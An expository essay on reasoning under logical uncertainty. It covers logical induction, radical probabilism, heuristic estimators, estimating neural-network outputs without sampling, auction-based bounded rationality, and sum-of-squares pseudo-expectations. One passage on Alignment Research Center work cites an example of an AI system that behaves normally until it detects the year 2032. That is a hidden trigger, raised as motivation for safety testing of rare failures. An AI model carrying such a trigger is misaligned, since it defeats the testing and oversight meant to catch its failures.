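Logical induction treats sentences as more basic than other quantities. It defines the expectation of a general quantity from the prices of sentences, the agent stores only those prices, and the standard of rationality applies to trades in sentences. But the prices need not fit any probability distribution over worlds while the agent is still thinking, so the theory does not start from probabilities in Kolmogorov's sense.

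### What the market expects of its later estimates

The main use of these expectations is to describe the market's opinion of itself. Its own future price for a sentence is a number that a program will eventually compute, so it is a logically uncertain variable. Let "now" be day n and "later" be a day that the market can identify in advance, such as day 2n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

E_now(X) ≈ E_now(E_later(X)),

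where the gap tends to zero along any series of variables that an efficient program can write out. Once the market has learned how its expectations work, it does not think that a value is low today while expecting to think it high tomorrow.

Demski's *Radical Probabilism* explains why with a pair of trades. Suppose an agent prices a statement at 50 cents today but expects to price it at 60 cents next week. A bookmaker buys a ticket on the statement from the agent for 50 cents and sells the agent a claim to next week's price for 60 cents. Next week, the bookmaker sells the ticket back at the new price and uses the money to pay the claim, keeping 10 cents. The argument works only if the agent has an expectation for next week's price, which could be any number from 0 to 1.

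The market also trusts its later estimates when it learns something about them. Roughly,

E_now(X | E_later(X) > 0.7) ≈ E_now(E_later(X) | E_later(X) > 0.7).

The right-hand side must be more than 0.7. So, conditional on its later estimate of X being more than 0.7, the market's current estimate of X is about 0.7 or more. This is close to Total Trust, the condition under which a client should let an expert make decisions, with the market at a later date as the expert. The resemblance holds only for late days, and only when the market's current probability that its later estimate will exceed 0.7 is not vanishingly small.

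A paradoxical sentence shows why the condition must be slightly blurred. Let S be "the later price of S is below 50 cents". If the later price is exactly 50 cents, S is false, so the market's current probability for S given that price should be near 0. Garrabrant and colleagues replace the sharp condition "the price is above the threshold" with one that switches on gradually. Given only that the later price is extremely close to 50 cents, the market's probability for S is about 0.5.

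### Learning without conditioning

A logical inductor updates by setting new prices every day in response to the traders' orders, rather than by conditioning. The orders change both when theorems arrive and when a trader finishes a longer calculation. The price of A after B is proved may differ from the earlier price of A given B.

Jeffrey, whose theory of desirability Demski adopted, had already defended such freedom under the name *radical probabilism*, though he had no interest in logical uncertainty. Demski treats logical induction as one way to develop Jeffrey's view. Jeffrey called the orthodox position dogmatic probabilism and rejected its three assumptions about changes of belief: that only observations justify them, that the agent becomes certain of whatever it observes, and that its probabilities conditional on the observation stay the same.

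Suppose an agent glimpses a cloth in dim light and becomes 80% sure that it is red. The agent thinks the cloth is 60% likely to be a lost scarf if it is red, and 10% likely if it is not. *Jeffrey updating* gives a new probability of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5 that the cloth is the scarf. Ordinary conditioning is the special case where the agent becomes certain of the colour. A mathematician can also use Jeffrey updating after a quick test suggests that a number is very probably prime.

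Jeffrey updating keeps the conditional probabilities of 60% and 10% fixed. Radical probabilism lets the agent revise them too, for instance after thinking harder about what the scarf looked like. This seems to conflict with a well-known argument that an agent loses money unless it updates by conditioning. Suppose an agent gives A a probability of 0.5 and prices B given A at 60 cents, but will price B at only 40 cents after learning A. A bookmaker sells the agent a ticket on B for 60 cents, refundable if A is false, and buys it back for 40 cents if A is true. The bookmaker also pays the agent 10 cents for a ticket that returns 20 cents if A is false. The bookmaker gains 10 cents whether or not A is true.

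Demski objects that this bookmaker knows in advance how the agent will change its mind. If the agent might just as easily move to 80 cents, the bookmaker could lose 20 cents on the resale. A bookmaker can always take money from someone who knows less, so the argument shows only that an agent should condition if it knows how it will update. Goldstein rejected the usual case for conditioning on similar grounds.

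A machine's updates can be unpredictable even though it follows a fixed program, because predicting the outcome of a long calculation may require carrying it out. Neither the machine nor an efficient trader can do that ahead of time, even with a copy of the program.

Radical probabilism still has demanding rules. An agent's beliefs must eventually settle, and its current belief must equal its expected future belief. Conditioning alone does not guarantee that beliefs settle. Suppose an agent is certain that a coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time, and thinks the two equally likely, but the coin is actually fair. Whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, the agent is back at 50:50, and the next toss moves it to 60:40 in favor of one hypothesis or the other. This happens infinitely often, so the agent's beliefs never settle.

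A defender of conditioning would say that the agent should have included the fair coin among its hypotheses. Demski accepts that this repairs the example, but is not sure whether some prior could repair every such example. A logical inductor doesn't need this repair, because a trader can profit from any price that keeps swinging.

These rules do not make every change of mind trustworthy. An agent that trusts its own thinking has no reason to trust the beliefs it would have after taking a drug that scrambled them. Two agents can both satisfy the rules without trusting each other.

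### Markets that price quantities directly

Kosoy has generalised logical induction so that the agent holds a full probability distribution every day. The distribution is over a compact space of worlds, which for mathematics could be the assignments of true and false to sentences that obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not". New theorems rule out parts of the space. A trader can bet on any quantity that varies continuously over the space, at a price equal to its expectation under that day's distribution.

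The market sets the price using a distribution that puts all its weight on worlds where the traders' combined order pays the most. The traders must then pay the highest sum the order could return, so they cannot gain. The day's beliefs are always coherent over the worlds not yet ruled out, so a conditional probability of 1,200 percent is impossible. The agent can still be unsure of a digit of pi, because some of these worlds contain undiscovered errors.

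This version needs no thresholds, since it treats sentences and other quantities alike. Because the space is compact, an agent that holds coherent expectations for all its continuous quantities has specified a probability distribution, so starting from expectations or from probabilities makes no difference to what it believes. But Kosoy deliberately ignores how much computation is needed, and a full distribution can take far more numbers to store than a list of prices.

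An intermediate design would store a price for some quantities as well as for each sentence. Neither of these constructions provides such a market that a computer could run. The following sketch is speculative and has no proof.

A share in a quantity X between 0 and 1 would pay X dollars. The method for finding prices should carry over, because a trader that buys only at $1 and sells only at $0 cannot gain from such a share either. Budgeting would be harder, because the algorithm must compute the worst plausible value of a trader's holdings. It could do this by solving a linear programme that treats each quantity as an unknown between 0 and 1 and imposes every linear relation proved so far. A trader could then correct a failure of additivity with three shares, whereas the 2016 design requires a bundle of threshold shares for each quantity.

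Such a market would store one number for each quantity instead of n, and would have a definite estimate even if its probabilities for the thresholds conflicted. There would probably be few other benefits, because traders in the existing market can already combine sentences into nearly the same claims.

### Betting on a game

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, change what a share in a sentence pays. They object that logical induction ignores the meaning of "for every" and "there is", so it does not connect the price of "some number has property F" with the prices of its instances as probability theory would. They also object that it takes a formal theory for granted. They think we would ideally trust a theory because traders who use it make money in the market.

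An ordinary prediction market can handle "Bob will die", because the claim will be confirmed if true. It can also handle "Bob is immortal" with a share that pays $1 immediately and requires repayment if Bob dies. But some sentences have no such test. For example, "there is a number at least as large as every number" is false, yet it comes out true if we check only the numbers up to 100, or up to any other limit, because the limit itself is the largest. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable payment rule can settle all sentences correctly in the limit once they contain four alternating layers of "for every" and "there is".

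They propose betting on a game between a Verifier and a Falsifier, adapted from the logician Jaakko Hintikka. When the sentence begins with "there is", the Verifier chooses a finite set of numbers to try. When it begins with "for every", the Falsifier chooses a finite set to test. The game continues until a computer can check the remaining claim, and the winner receives $1. In the example, the Verifier names some numbers, the Falsifier names a larger one, and the Verifier loses.

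The price of a sentence is what traders will pay to play as Verifier, and it can differ from their confidence that the sentence is true. Suppose a trader is certain that there are only finitely many twin primes but has no idea where they stop. To win, it must name a number with no twin primes beyond it, so it might pay much less than $1 for a sentence it is sure of. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that this differs from ordinary prediction markets and connect it with constructivism, the view that proving something exists requires being able to produce it. Their market still prices all-or-nothing claims, so it does not give other quantities a more basic role than logical induction does.

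### The cost of waiting

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It searches for prices by brute force and checks each candidate against every combination of truth values for the sentences in the day's orders. The number of combinations can double with each additional sentence. They did not calculate the algorithm's running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. A different logical inductor might find its prices without simulating any traders.

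Even a faster algorithm could not guarantee, for every provable sentence, when its price will become accurate. Suppose a computable formula gave, for every provable sentence and every margin of error, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1. We could then test whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching its price. If a proof exists, the search finds it. If not, the price settles below $1, and eventually it is further below $1 than the formula allows for a provable sentence by that day. This test would decide provability for all sentences, which no program can do.

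This result rules out a single formula for all sentences. Useful guarantees about limited classes of sentences are still possible, but the 2016 theorems mostly do not provide them. An agent that has to act on day 17 therefore cannot tell from the criterion whether its expectations are good enough to use. It also cannot direct the algorithm's computation towards the question it needs to answer, such as whether a particular program will finish in time.

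Garrabrant and colleagues defend the theory as an ideal for practical methods to approximate. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which uses every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to the simple ones. No computer can run Solomonoff's method, but practical programs that combine the forecasts of many experts follow a similar plan and often work well. An approximation of logical induction might use a few fast traders in a limited subject and adjust prices in small steps until they are roughly stable. Garrabrant and colleagues left it to future experiments to test whether such a program would learn to respect logical relationships.

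## Can an agent reason and choose with single estimates?

A logical inductor builds its estimate of a number from the prices of many sentences. In two other theories, a limited reasoner produces a single estimate directly. In one, a program estimates mathematical quantities. In the other, an agent estimates the reward it will get from the option it chooses.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess at the expression's value. They call this guess a "subjective expected value". Like de Finetti, they recover the probability of a statement as the expectation of its indicator. They compare the estimator to a proof checker, which returns no verdict until it receives a proof or a disproof, and note that the estimator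 always returns a number and changes it as more arguments arrive.

### Assuming independence until someone objects

Christiano and colleagues want the estimator to start from the *presumption of independence*. If no argument connects X and Y, it should estimate their product as E(X) × E(Y), then revise that estimate if it receives an argument that does connect them. Mathematicians often reason this way informally. A standard example is estimating the number of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13).

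A random whole number between 1 and N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, both are true with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N. Near 10,000, that is about 1.2 pairs in every 100 numbers.

Simple arguments improve the estimate. A prime x above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. A prime above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, x + 2 is divisible by 3. So the probability that x + 2 is not divisible by 3 is 1/2 instead of the usual 2/3, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The same reasoning for 5 gives a factor of 15/16, and the factors for larger primes get closer to 1. Together, these corrections raise the original estimate by about 30%, to nearly 1.6 pairs in every 100 numbers near 10,000.

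There are in fact four pairs between 10,000 and 10,100. We can't tell from the estimate of 1.6 alone how surprising that is. But if we also presume that the pairs are independent of each other, we should expect four or more about 7% of the time and none about 21%.

The presumption of independence can also fail completely. If we treat whether x is prime and whether x + 1 is prime as independent, we predict with probability 1 that there are infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of uncertainty. The estimator's probabilities cover chance, such as an unusual cluster of twin primes, but not the possibility that someone will point out a connection the estimator has missed.

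Equations between powers show how the presumption of independence can succeed or fail. In 1769, Leonhard Euler conjectured that no positive whole numbers satisfy a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴. The presumption instead predicts infinitely many solutions, spaced very far apart, and a mathematician found one in 1988. The smallest has d = 422,481. For a³ + b³ = c³, the presumption again predicts a solution with probability 1, but there are none. A more careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. An estimator given this argument should lower its probability of a solution from 1 to 0.

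### Six properties and a bad estimator

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have:

- The estimate of a fixed number is that number.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- If someone proves that X is at least 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments come with it.
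- An irrelevant argument makes no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

The first three properties resemble de Finetti's rules, but the estimates have to stay only within the limits that the estimator's arguments prove. For example, it can estimate an uncomputed digit of pi at 4.5 until it receives a calculation of that digit. Its estimates must also add up correctly from the start, whereas a logical inductor's do so only in the long run. Christiano and colleagues state the properties about irrelevance and independence only informally, and they know of no estimator that has all six properties.

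The midpoint estimator is a deliberately bad example that shows how an estimator can break the second rule, linearity. It accepts proofs that a quantity lies between two limits, and returns the number halfway between the tightest limits it has received. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, but their definitions are so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. The products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) are also 0 or 1, so the midpoint estimator puts each of them at 1/2. These estimates add up to 2, but the true total is 1, because exactly one of the four products is 1 whatever A and B are. The presumption of independence would put each product at 1/4, which gives the correct total.

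### Can an estimator predict its own errors?

In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) also require that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. Without any calculations, the estimator should estimate each digit at 4.5 and the sum at 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. A proof that the second is 4 lowers it back to 90, and after all twenty proofs the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

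Suppose the estimator has received only the first proof, and we ask it to estimate what its own estimate will be after the second. *Iterated estimation* requires it to answer 90.5. If it expected to move up or down, it should have moved already. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be some of those arguments. The condition is then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

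Logical inductors satisfy a similar condition in the long run. A related condition, *error orthogonality*, requires the estimator to regard the error in its later estimate of Y as uncorrelated with any estimate it makes from the same arguments or fewer. Goldstein's argument about future beliefs led to much the same requirement.

However, a programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by adding a special rule that returns the estimator's current estimate whenever someone asks about its later one. This would not improve any other estimate. Both conditions also concern how the estimator treats its own code, so they offer little help in deciding how it should treat simple expressions.

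The researchers therefore tried an objective version, which they call *accuracy*. It starts with a probability distribution over expressions Y and a *predictor* X, a number calculated from each expression. The estimator is accurate with respect to X if (Y − G(Y)) × X averages zero over the distribution. If X is always 1, this means the errors average zero. For any other predictor, it means adding a fixed multiple of X to every estimate cannot reduce the expected squared error. Linear regression achieves this for several predictors at once, using the same projection as Bayes linear statistics, with the predictors in place of the data.

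Christiano and colleagues rejected accuracy because of two test problems. In one, they wanted to estimate the average product of many quantities with a joint normal distribution. This average is the sum of an enormous number of terms, and a simple argument may give the total of some of them. To combine two such partial totals by regression, the estimator must work out how strongly they are correlated. Christiano and colleagues proved that this is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical puzzle. They conjecture that no other efficient way of combining the totals is accurate either. They found an approximately accurate sampling method, but it can be very slow when the partial totals overlap heavily.

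The other problem was to estimate the *permanent* of a square table of numbers. To calculate a permanent, we choose one entry from every row so that no two are in the same column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products for all possible choices. Three different presumptions of independence give three quick estimates, one from the row totals, one from the column totals and one from the grand total. Regression combines these estimates accurately, but the result can be negative even if the table has no negative entries, as with a 3 × 3 table of a single 1 and eight 0s. A more natural combination multiplies the row estimate by the column estimate and divides by the grand-total estimate. It correctly gives 0 for this table, but it fails the test of accuracy.

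The choice of distribution was also arbitrary, though the estimate was meant to depend only on the arguments. The researchers still think a good estimator's errors should be unpredictable, but they have no formal version of this principle that satisfies them. Linearity and respect for proofs are not enough on their own. For logical circuits, a linear programme can find estimates with both properties, but adding an uninformative argument can change those estimates.

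A valid argument can sometimes make even an ideal estimator's estimate less accurate. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the estimator puts their sum at 0. A proof that A is 1 should raise the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has moved the estimate further from the truth. Someone who chose which proofs to supply could mislead the estimator deliberately, so anyone who relies on the estimate needs to know how the arguments were selected.

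### When the parts are not independent

Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote their paper at the Alignment Research Center, which hopes to use such estimates to make AI systems safer. A system may fail catastrophically on so few inputs that random testing would almost never find one. Hilton (2025) pointed out in a talk, *Low probability estimation*, that such failures can become much more common when conditions change. His example was a system that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

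The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 research update, explains how knowing a system's structure could help us estimate the probability of a rare event. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million, so that its own probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them would take only about three million.

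That answer holds only if the three events are independent. If they always happen together, the probability of a catastrophe is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher. The three separate estimates are the same in both cases, so to tell the cases apart, the agent also needs an expectation for the product of the three indicators.

Christiano and colleagues give a milder example. A small logical circuit with three input bits outputs 1 when exactly one of two internal gates is 1. Each gate is 1 with probability 3/8. If the gates were independent, the circuit would output 1 with probability 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64, or about 0.47. But the gates share an input and tend to have the same value. The expectation of their product is 1/4, not the 9/64 that independence would imply, so the true probability is 3/8 + 3/8 − 2 × 1/4 = 1/4. The agent can therefore get the right answer using only expectations,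 but it has to keep one for the product as well as one for each gate.

A single estimate can also mislead an agent that applies a nonlinear function to it. Many artificial neurons, for example, use a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If the input has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the mean output is about 0.4. An agent that knew only the input's mean and applied the function to it would get 0.

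### Estimating a network's output without running it

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) show how much can be estimated from a longer list of expectations in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network in which each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a rule such as "replace negatives with 0". The researchers chose the weights at random, then estimated that particular network's average output over normally distributed inputs without running it on any of them.

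Their method describes each layer by its *cumulants*, which can all be calculated from expectations of products. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far the layer's values depart from a joint normal distribution. The method calculates each layer's cumulants, up to some maximum order K, from those of the previous layer. Greater accuracy requires more cumulants. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 means, 32,896 variances and covariances, and about 2.8 million third-order cumulants, although Wu and colleagues found a more compact way to store the highest order.

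The squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/nᴷ as n, the number of neurons in each layer, increases. To reach a typical error of ε, random sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², and the best version of the new method takes time proportional to n/ε². In theory, the new method is therefore faster by a factor of n, ignoring constants. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, neurons that apply polynomial functions, and a target for ε² no larger than about 1/n².

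In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the new method outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers, and by a factor of 10 to 100 in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling when K was 4. Wu and colleagues compared the methods by the amount of arithmetic they required. The new method did less well when measured by running time, because minor operations took up most of that time.

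The results were most striking for rare events. The researchers estimated the probability that a number in the network would exceed a high threshold, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 random samples would need. With that many samples, sampling is worse than always guessing zero when the probability is below 1 in 5,695. The new method's typical error stayed under 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, and it beat every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

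These results are for random networks, and training adds structure that the method ignores. The Alignment Research Center had already warned that for badly chosen weights, the largest cumulants may be of high order, so an estimator that drops them could be very inaccurate. Wu and colleagues did use their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, but their method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. The Alignment Research Center has since launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

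The organisation's broader conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that every network has a short explanation of its structure that would let an estimator do at least as well as random sampling in the same time. People may be unable to understand the explanation. The estimator must work by deduction, which can produce odd answers when the explanation is poor. Suppose the only argument it has suggests that a program's average output is 0. It then runs the program on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. The estimator should return 100/2ⁿ because no argument connects these inputs with the rest, whereas treating them as a sample would give an average near 1.

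An agent without a good explanation would do better to trust the sample. Logical inductors, by contrast, can learn from experience which kinds of argument to trust. Christiano and colleagues observe that a logical inductor would not revise its probability for the twin prime conjecture just because someone showed it the heuristic argument, but would eventually learn to trust such arguments after seeing them succeed.

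### Bidding for the right to decide

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses single estimates in a theory of choice, and its agent learns from experience. In each round, the agent chooses one option from a finite set, states an estimate of the reward it will receive, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory does not define rewards for the options the agent turned down.

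Suppose an agent must choose between a certain reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. Computing the digit is probably infeasible, so taking the 0.6 seems rational. Oesterheld and colleagues want a theory that explains why.

In this theory, a *hypothesis* is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for taking it. The agent has a list of hypotheses, such as all those it can run within some time limit. It must meet two requirements. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

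An auction among hypotheses produces an agent that reasons and chooses with single estimates. Each hypothesis has an account. It recommends an option and bids the reward it predicts for that option, or its whole balance if that is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which shrinks over time but whose total grows without limit.

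Suppose hypothesis A promises 0.6 for an option that always pays 0.6, and has a large balance. Hypothesis B promises 0.9 for an option that always pays 0.5, and has a balance of 1.2. Ignoring allowances, B wins the first round with a bid of 0.9, collects 0.5 and has 0.8 left. It wins the next round by bidding all 0.8, and is left with 0.5. A now outbids B, pays 0.6 and gets 0.6 back. B can win again only when its allowance has raised its balance above 0.6, so the agent keeps testing B, but more and more rarely.

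The auction also prevents the agent from overestimating on average in the long run. An account that has been positive can't fall below zero, so total bids can never exceed total rewards by more than the total allowance. Because the allowance per round shrinks to zero, the average overestimate does too.

### What the agent learns

Suppose that in each round the agent can either bet on a different remote digit of pi or take a sure payment x, which varies from round to round. A hypothesis that always takes x and promises x keeps its promises exactly, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. A hypothesis that always bets on the digit and promises 0.49 earns more on average than it promises, as long as the agent can't predict the digits. The agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 too, and by the same argument at least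 0.499, and so on.

In the long run, the agent must estimate at least the larger of x and 1/2, and it must earn that much because it may not overestimate. To do so, it must take x when x is above 1/2 and bet on the digit when x is below 1/2, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. The agent therefore acts as if each digit had a 1/2 probability of being 1, although it need not store any probability.

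Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose an efficient program can find an option in each round and calculate a minimum reward that the option is sure to give. The agent's long-run average reward will then be at least the average of those minimums. The same holds for options with unpredictable rewards if an efficient program can calculate their average rewards. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. It needs the extra time because a hypothesis could otherwise compute the agent's next choice, recommend a different option and estimate its reward at 1, and the agent would never test that estimate.

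These guarantees, like those of logical induction, concern the long run. The agent may bet foolishly on the first million digits, and the guarantees don't cover a bet that the agent will face only once. The theory also doesn't require the agent's estimates to be consistent with one another. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version could provide the kind of coherence that logical inductors have.

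Under the theory, two such agents playing a game can also reach many different outcomes. In the earlier example of the twins who act nice or nasty, each can guarantee itself 1 by acting nasty. Two agents that meet the standard may settle on both being nice nearly all the time, which gives them 5 each, even though each cares only about the current round. They may also settle close to any other pattern of play that gives both more than 1 on average.

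### Options not taken

The agent is designed to estimate only the value of the option it chooses. Suppose it can take a safe reward of 0.5 or a second option that gives a reward of 1 if the agent's own program takes the safe option in this very problem, and 0 otherwise. Whichever option the agent takes, the other is worth more, so no agent can know both values in advance and still choose the better one. The auction avoids this contradiction because a hypothesis that recommends the safe option and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always correct. The agent learns to take the safe option in nearly every round, without having to estimate what the second option would have been worth.

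Theories of learning commonly judge an agent by its regret, which here means how far its reward falls short of what the best available option would have given. In this problem, the regret is 0.5 whichever option the agent chooses. An agent can keep its average regret low if it can randomize in a way its environment cannot predict, but Oesterheld and colleagues do not want rationality to depend on that ability.

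Oesterheld and colleagues also show that low regret can be a bad goal. Suppose a predictor sets the rewards according to p, the probability that the agent will choose option A. Option A pays 1/4 + p/2, and option B always pays p/4 more than A. An agent that is certain to choose A receives 3/4, but its regret is 1/4 because B would have paid 1. An agent that is certain to choose B has no regret but receives only 1/4. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer the agent that receives 3/4. Philosophers who think we should choose actions by their causal effects would object that B never pays less than A.

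An agent that estimates only the reward of its own choice cannot answer some ordinary questions about the options it rejected. A farmer who planted wheat may want to know how much barley would have earned, to advise a neighbour or decide whether the choice was a mistake. In this theory, a rejected hypothesis may promise 0.8 for barley, but nothing makes that bid a good estimate of what barley would have earned. Comparing the options with a logical inductor's probabilities does not solve the problem either, because it also requires judging what would happen if the agent did something it is not going to do.

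## What beliefs can an agent with limited computation keep coherent?

The auction among hypotheses shows that an agent can learn to choose well while its estimates contradict one another. To make its estimates coherent, the agent has to find the contradictions, which can take an enormous amount of computation even when there are finitely many worlds and each is easy to describe.

### Why coherence is hard to check

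Suppose an agent assigns probabilities to a set of statements, each built from k basic claims with "and", "or" and "not". The probabilities are coherent if some distribution over the 2ᵏ combinations of true and false produces all of them. A linear programme can check this, but it needs one unknown for every combination.

No fast method is known. The problem is *NP-complete*, which means that a computer can quickly verify a "yes" answer given the right evidence, but a fast way to find the answer would also solve a vast family of other problems that have no known fast solution. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) traces the result to papers from 1988 and 1991.

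Checking whether probabilities are coherent is hard because it can require solving a logic puzzle made of conditions such as "A or B or not-C". Suppose an agent gives every condition in the puzzle a probability of 1. If some combination of facts meets all the conditions, the agent is coherent, because it can give that combination a probability of 1. If no combination does, no distribution fits. A fast test of coherence could therefore be used to decide quickly whether any such puzzle has a solution, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. When n stated probabilities are coherent, there is a short proof of it, because some distribution over at most n + 1 combinations fits them.

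Switching to expectations does not, in general, make coherence easier to check. Suppose a puzzle has m conditions, N is the number that are true, and the agent's only belief is that the expectation of N is m. N can never exceed m, so this belief is coherent only if the puzzle has a solution. Of de Finetti's two rules, additivity is easy to check. The other rule, that a price must lie within the range of its quantity, can be hard to check because finding the largest value of N can mean searching through all the worlds. Halpern and Pucella's logic of expectation is NP-complete for the same reason.

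### Expectations that pass every simple check

A limited agent could replace the range rule with something easier. Barak and Steurer (2014), in *Sum-of-squares proofs and the quest toward optimal algorithms*, use the fact that a square is never negative, which anyone can see without searching the worlds. A *pseudo-expectation* of degree d assigns a value to every polynomial of degree at most d in the agent's variables. It must satisfy three conditions:

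- The value of the constant 1 is 1.
- Values add and scale as expectations do.
- The square of any polynomial of degree at most d/2 has a value of 0 or more.

Barak and Steurer remark that these conditions capture a surprising share of what people use about expectations in proofs.

A computer can find a pseudo-expectation by *semidefinite programming*. It puts the values of products of variables into a square table and requires that the table never give a negative value to the square of a weighted sum of the variables. Standard algorithms can optimise any weighted sum of the entries under this requirement, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the table. An agent that uses Bayes linear statistics already keeps such a table, and its rule that no weighted sum may have a negative variance is equivalent to the degree-2 condition.

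For an example of what such checks miss, let x, y and z record how three committee members will vote, with 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The agent gives each vote an expectation of 0 and each of the products xy, yz and zx an expectation of −1/2. In other words, it thinks that any two members will disagree with probability 3/4. For any numbers a, b, c and d, its value for the square of a + bx + cy + dz is

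a² + ½[(b − c)² + (c − d)² + (d − b)²],

which is never negative. The agent passes every degree-2 check.

But the agent's beliefs are incoherent. Each member can vote only two ways, so at least two of the three must agree. If exactly two agree, one product is 1 and the other two are −1, so the total is −1. If all three agree, the total is 3. The agent expects −1.5, which is lower than either total. A trader can therefore buy claims to all three products at the agent's price of −0.5 each, which means that the agent pays the trader 1.5. The trader will owe at most 1 when the votes are counted, and so keeps at least 0.5 whatever the result.

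The agent's value for (x + y + z)² is 3 + 2 × (−1.5) = 0, and a degree-2 check asks only that this not be negative. The trader has noticed that three odd numbers have an odd sum, whose square is at least 1. Checks of degree 4 also find the mistake. When every variable is 1 or −1,

(1 + xy + yz + zx)² = 4(1 + xy + yz + zx),

and the agent's value for the right-hand side is 4 × (1 − 1.5) = −2.

An agent can thus make its beliefs more coherent by checking them to a higher degree. With n variables of this kind, checks up to degree 2n detect every incoherence, because the indicator of each complete world is a polynomial of degree n and equals its own square. At that degree, however, the agent stores as many numbers as a full distribution needs.

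We can also describe pseudo-expectations in terms of trade, by requiring a trader who claims a sure gain to prove it by writing the gain as a positive constant plus a sum of squares. *Sum-of-squares proofs* of degree d use only polynomials up to that degree. *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (2024) describes pseudo-expectations as the duals of such proofs. So for variables with known bounds, the agent's prices extend to a pseudo-expectation of degree d exactly when no trader has a degree-d proof of a sure gain. This guarantee covers traders with limited proofs and applies immediately, whereas a logical inductor in the long run resists exploitation by traders with limited running time.

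### Accepting only bets that are visibly safe

Benavoli, Facchini and colleagues (2017), in *Sum-Of-Squares for bounded rationality*, made these ideas into a theory of rational betting. They started from the theory in which an agent marks gambles as acceptable. A fully rational agent must accept every gamble that cannot lose and refuse every gamble that is sure to lose. Benavoli and colleagues asked how the agent is supposed to recognise them. Suppose a gamble pays

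4x⁴ + 4x³y − 3x²y² + 5y⁴,

where x and y are unknown numbers. The minus sign makes it look risky, but the payment equals (2x² − 2y² + xy)² + (y² + 2xy)², so it can never be negative.

Testing whether a polynomial is ever negative is NP-hard in general, but testing whether it is a sum of squares, and therefore never negative, takes only polynomial time. Benavoli and colleagues therefore require the agent to accept a gamble if it is a sum of squares up to a chosen degree, and to refuse a sure loss if its negative is such a sum. The agent must still accept sums and positive multiples of gambles it accepts, as in the standard theory.

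The two standards differ because some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares. David Hilbert proved in 1888 that the two properties coincide only for polynomials in one variable, polynomials of degree 2, and polynomials of degree 4 in two variables. One polynomial outside those cases is 1 + x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − x²y², which is never below 26/27. Benavoli and colleagues describe a set of expectations that passes all the checks up to degree 6 but gives this polynomial an expectation of −31. An agent with those expectations would pay to get rid of something that always brings in money. Under the relaxed rules the agent is not irrational, because in general it could not be expected to spot such a mistake.

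No probability distribution produces a value of −31, so the agent's expectations are weighted averages over worlds only if some weights are negative. In the committee example, a total of −1.5 from the three products also requires a negative weight, with −1/8 on "all three agree" and 9/8 on everything else. De Finetti would call a negative probability incoherent, but Benavoli and colleagues treat it as a consequence of limited computation.

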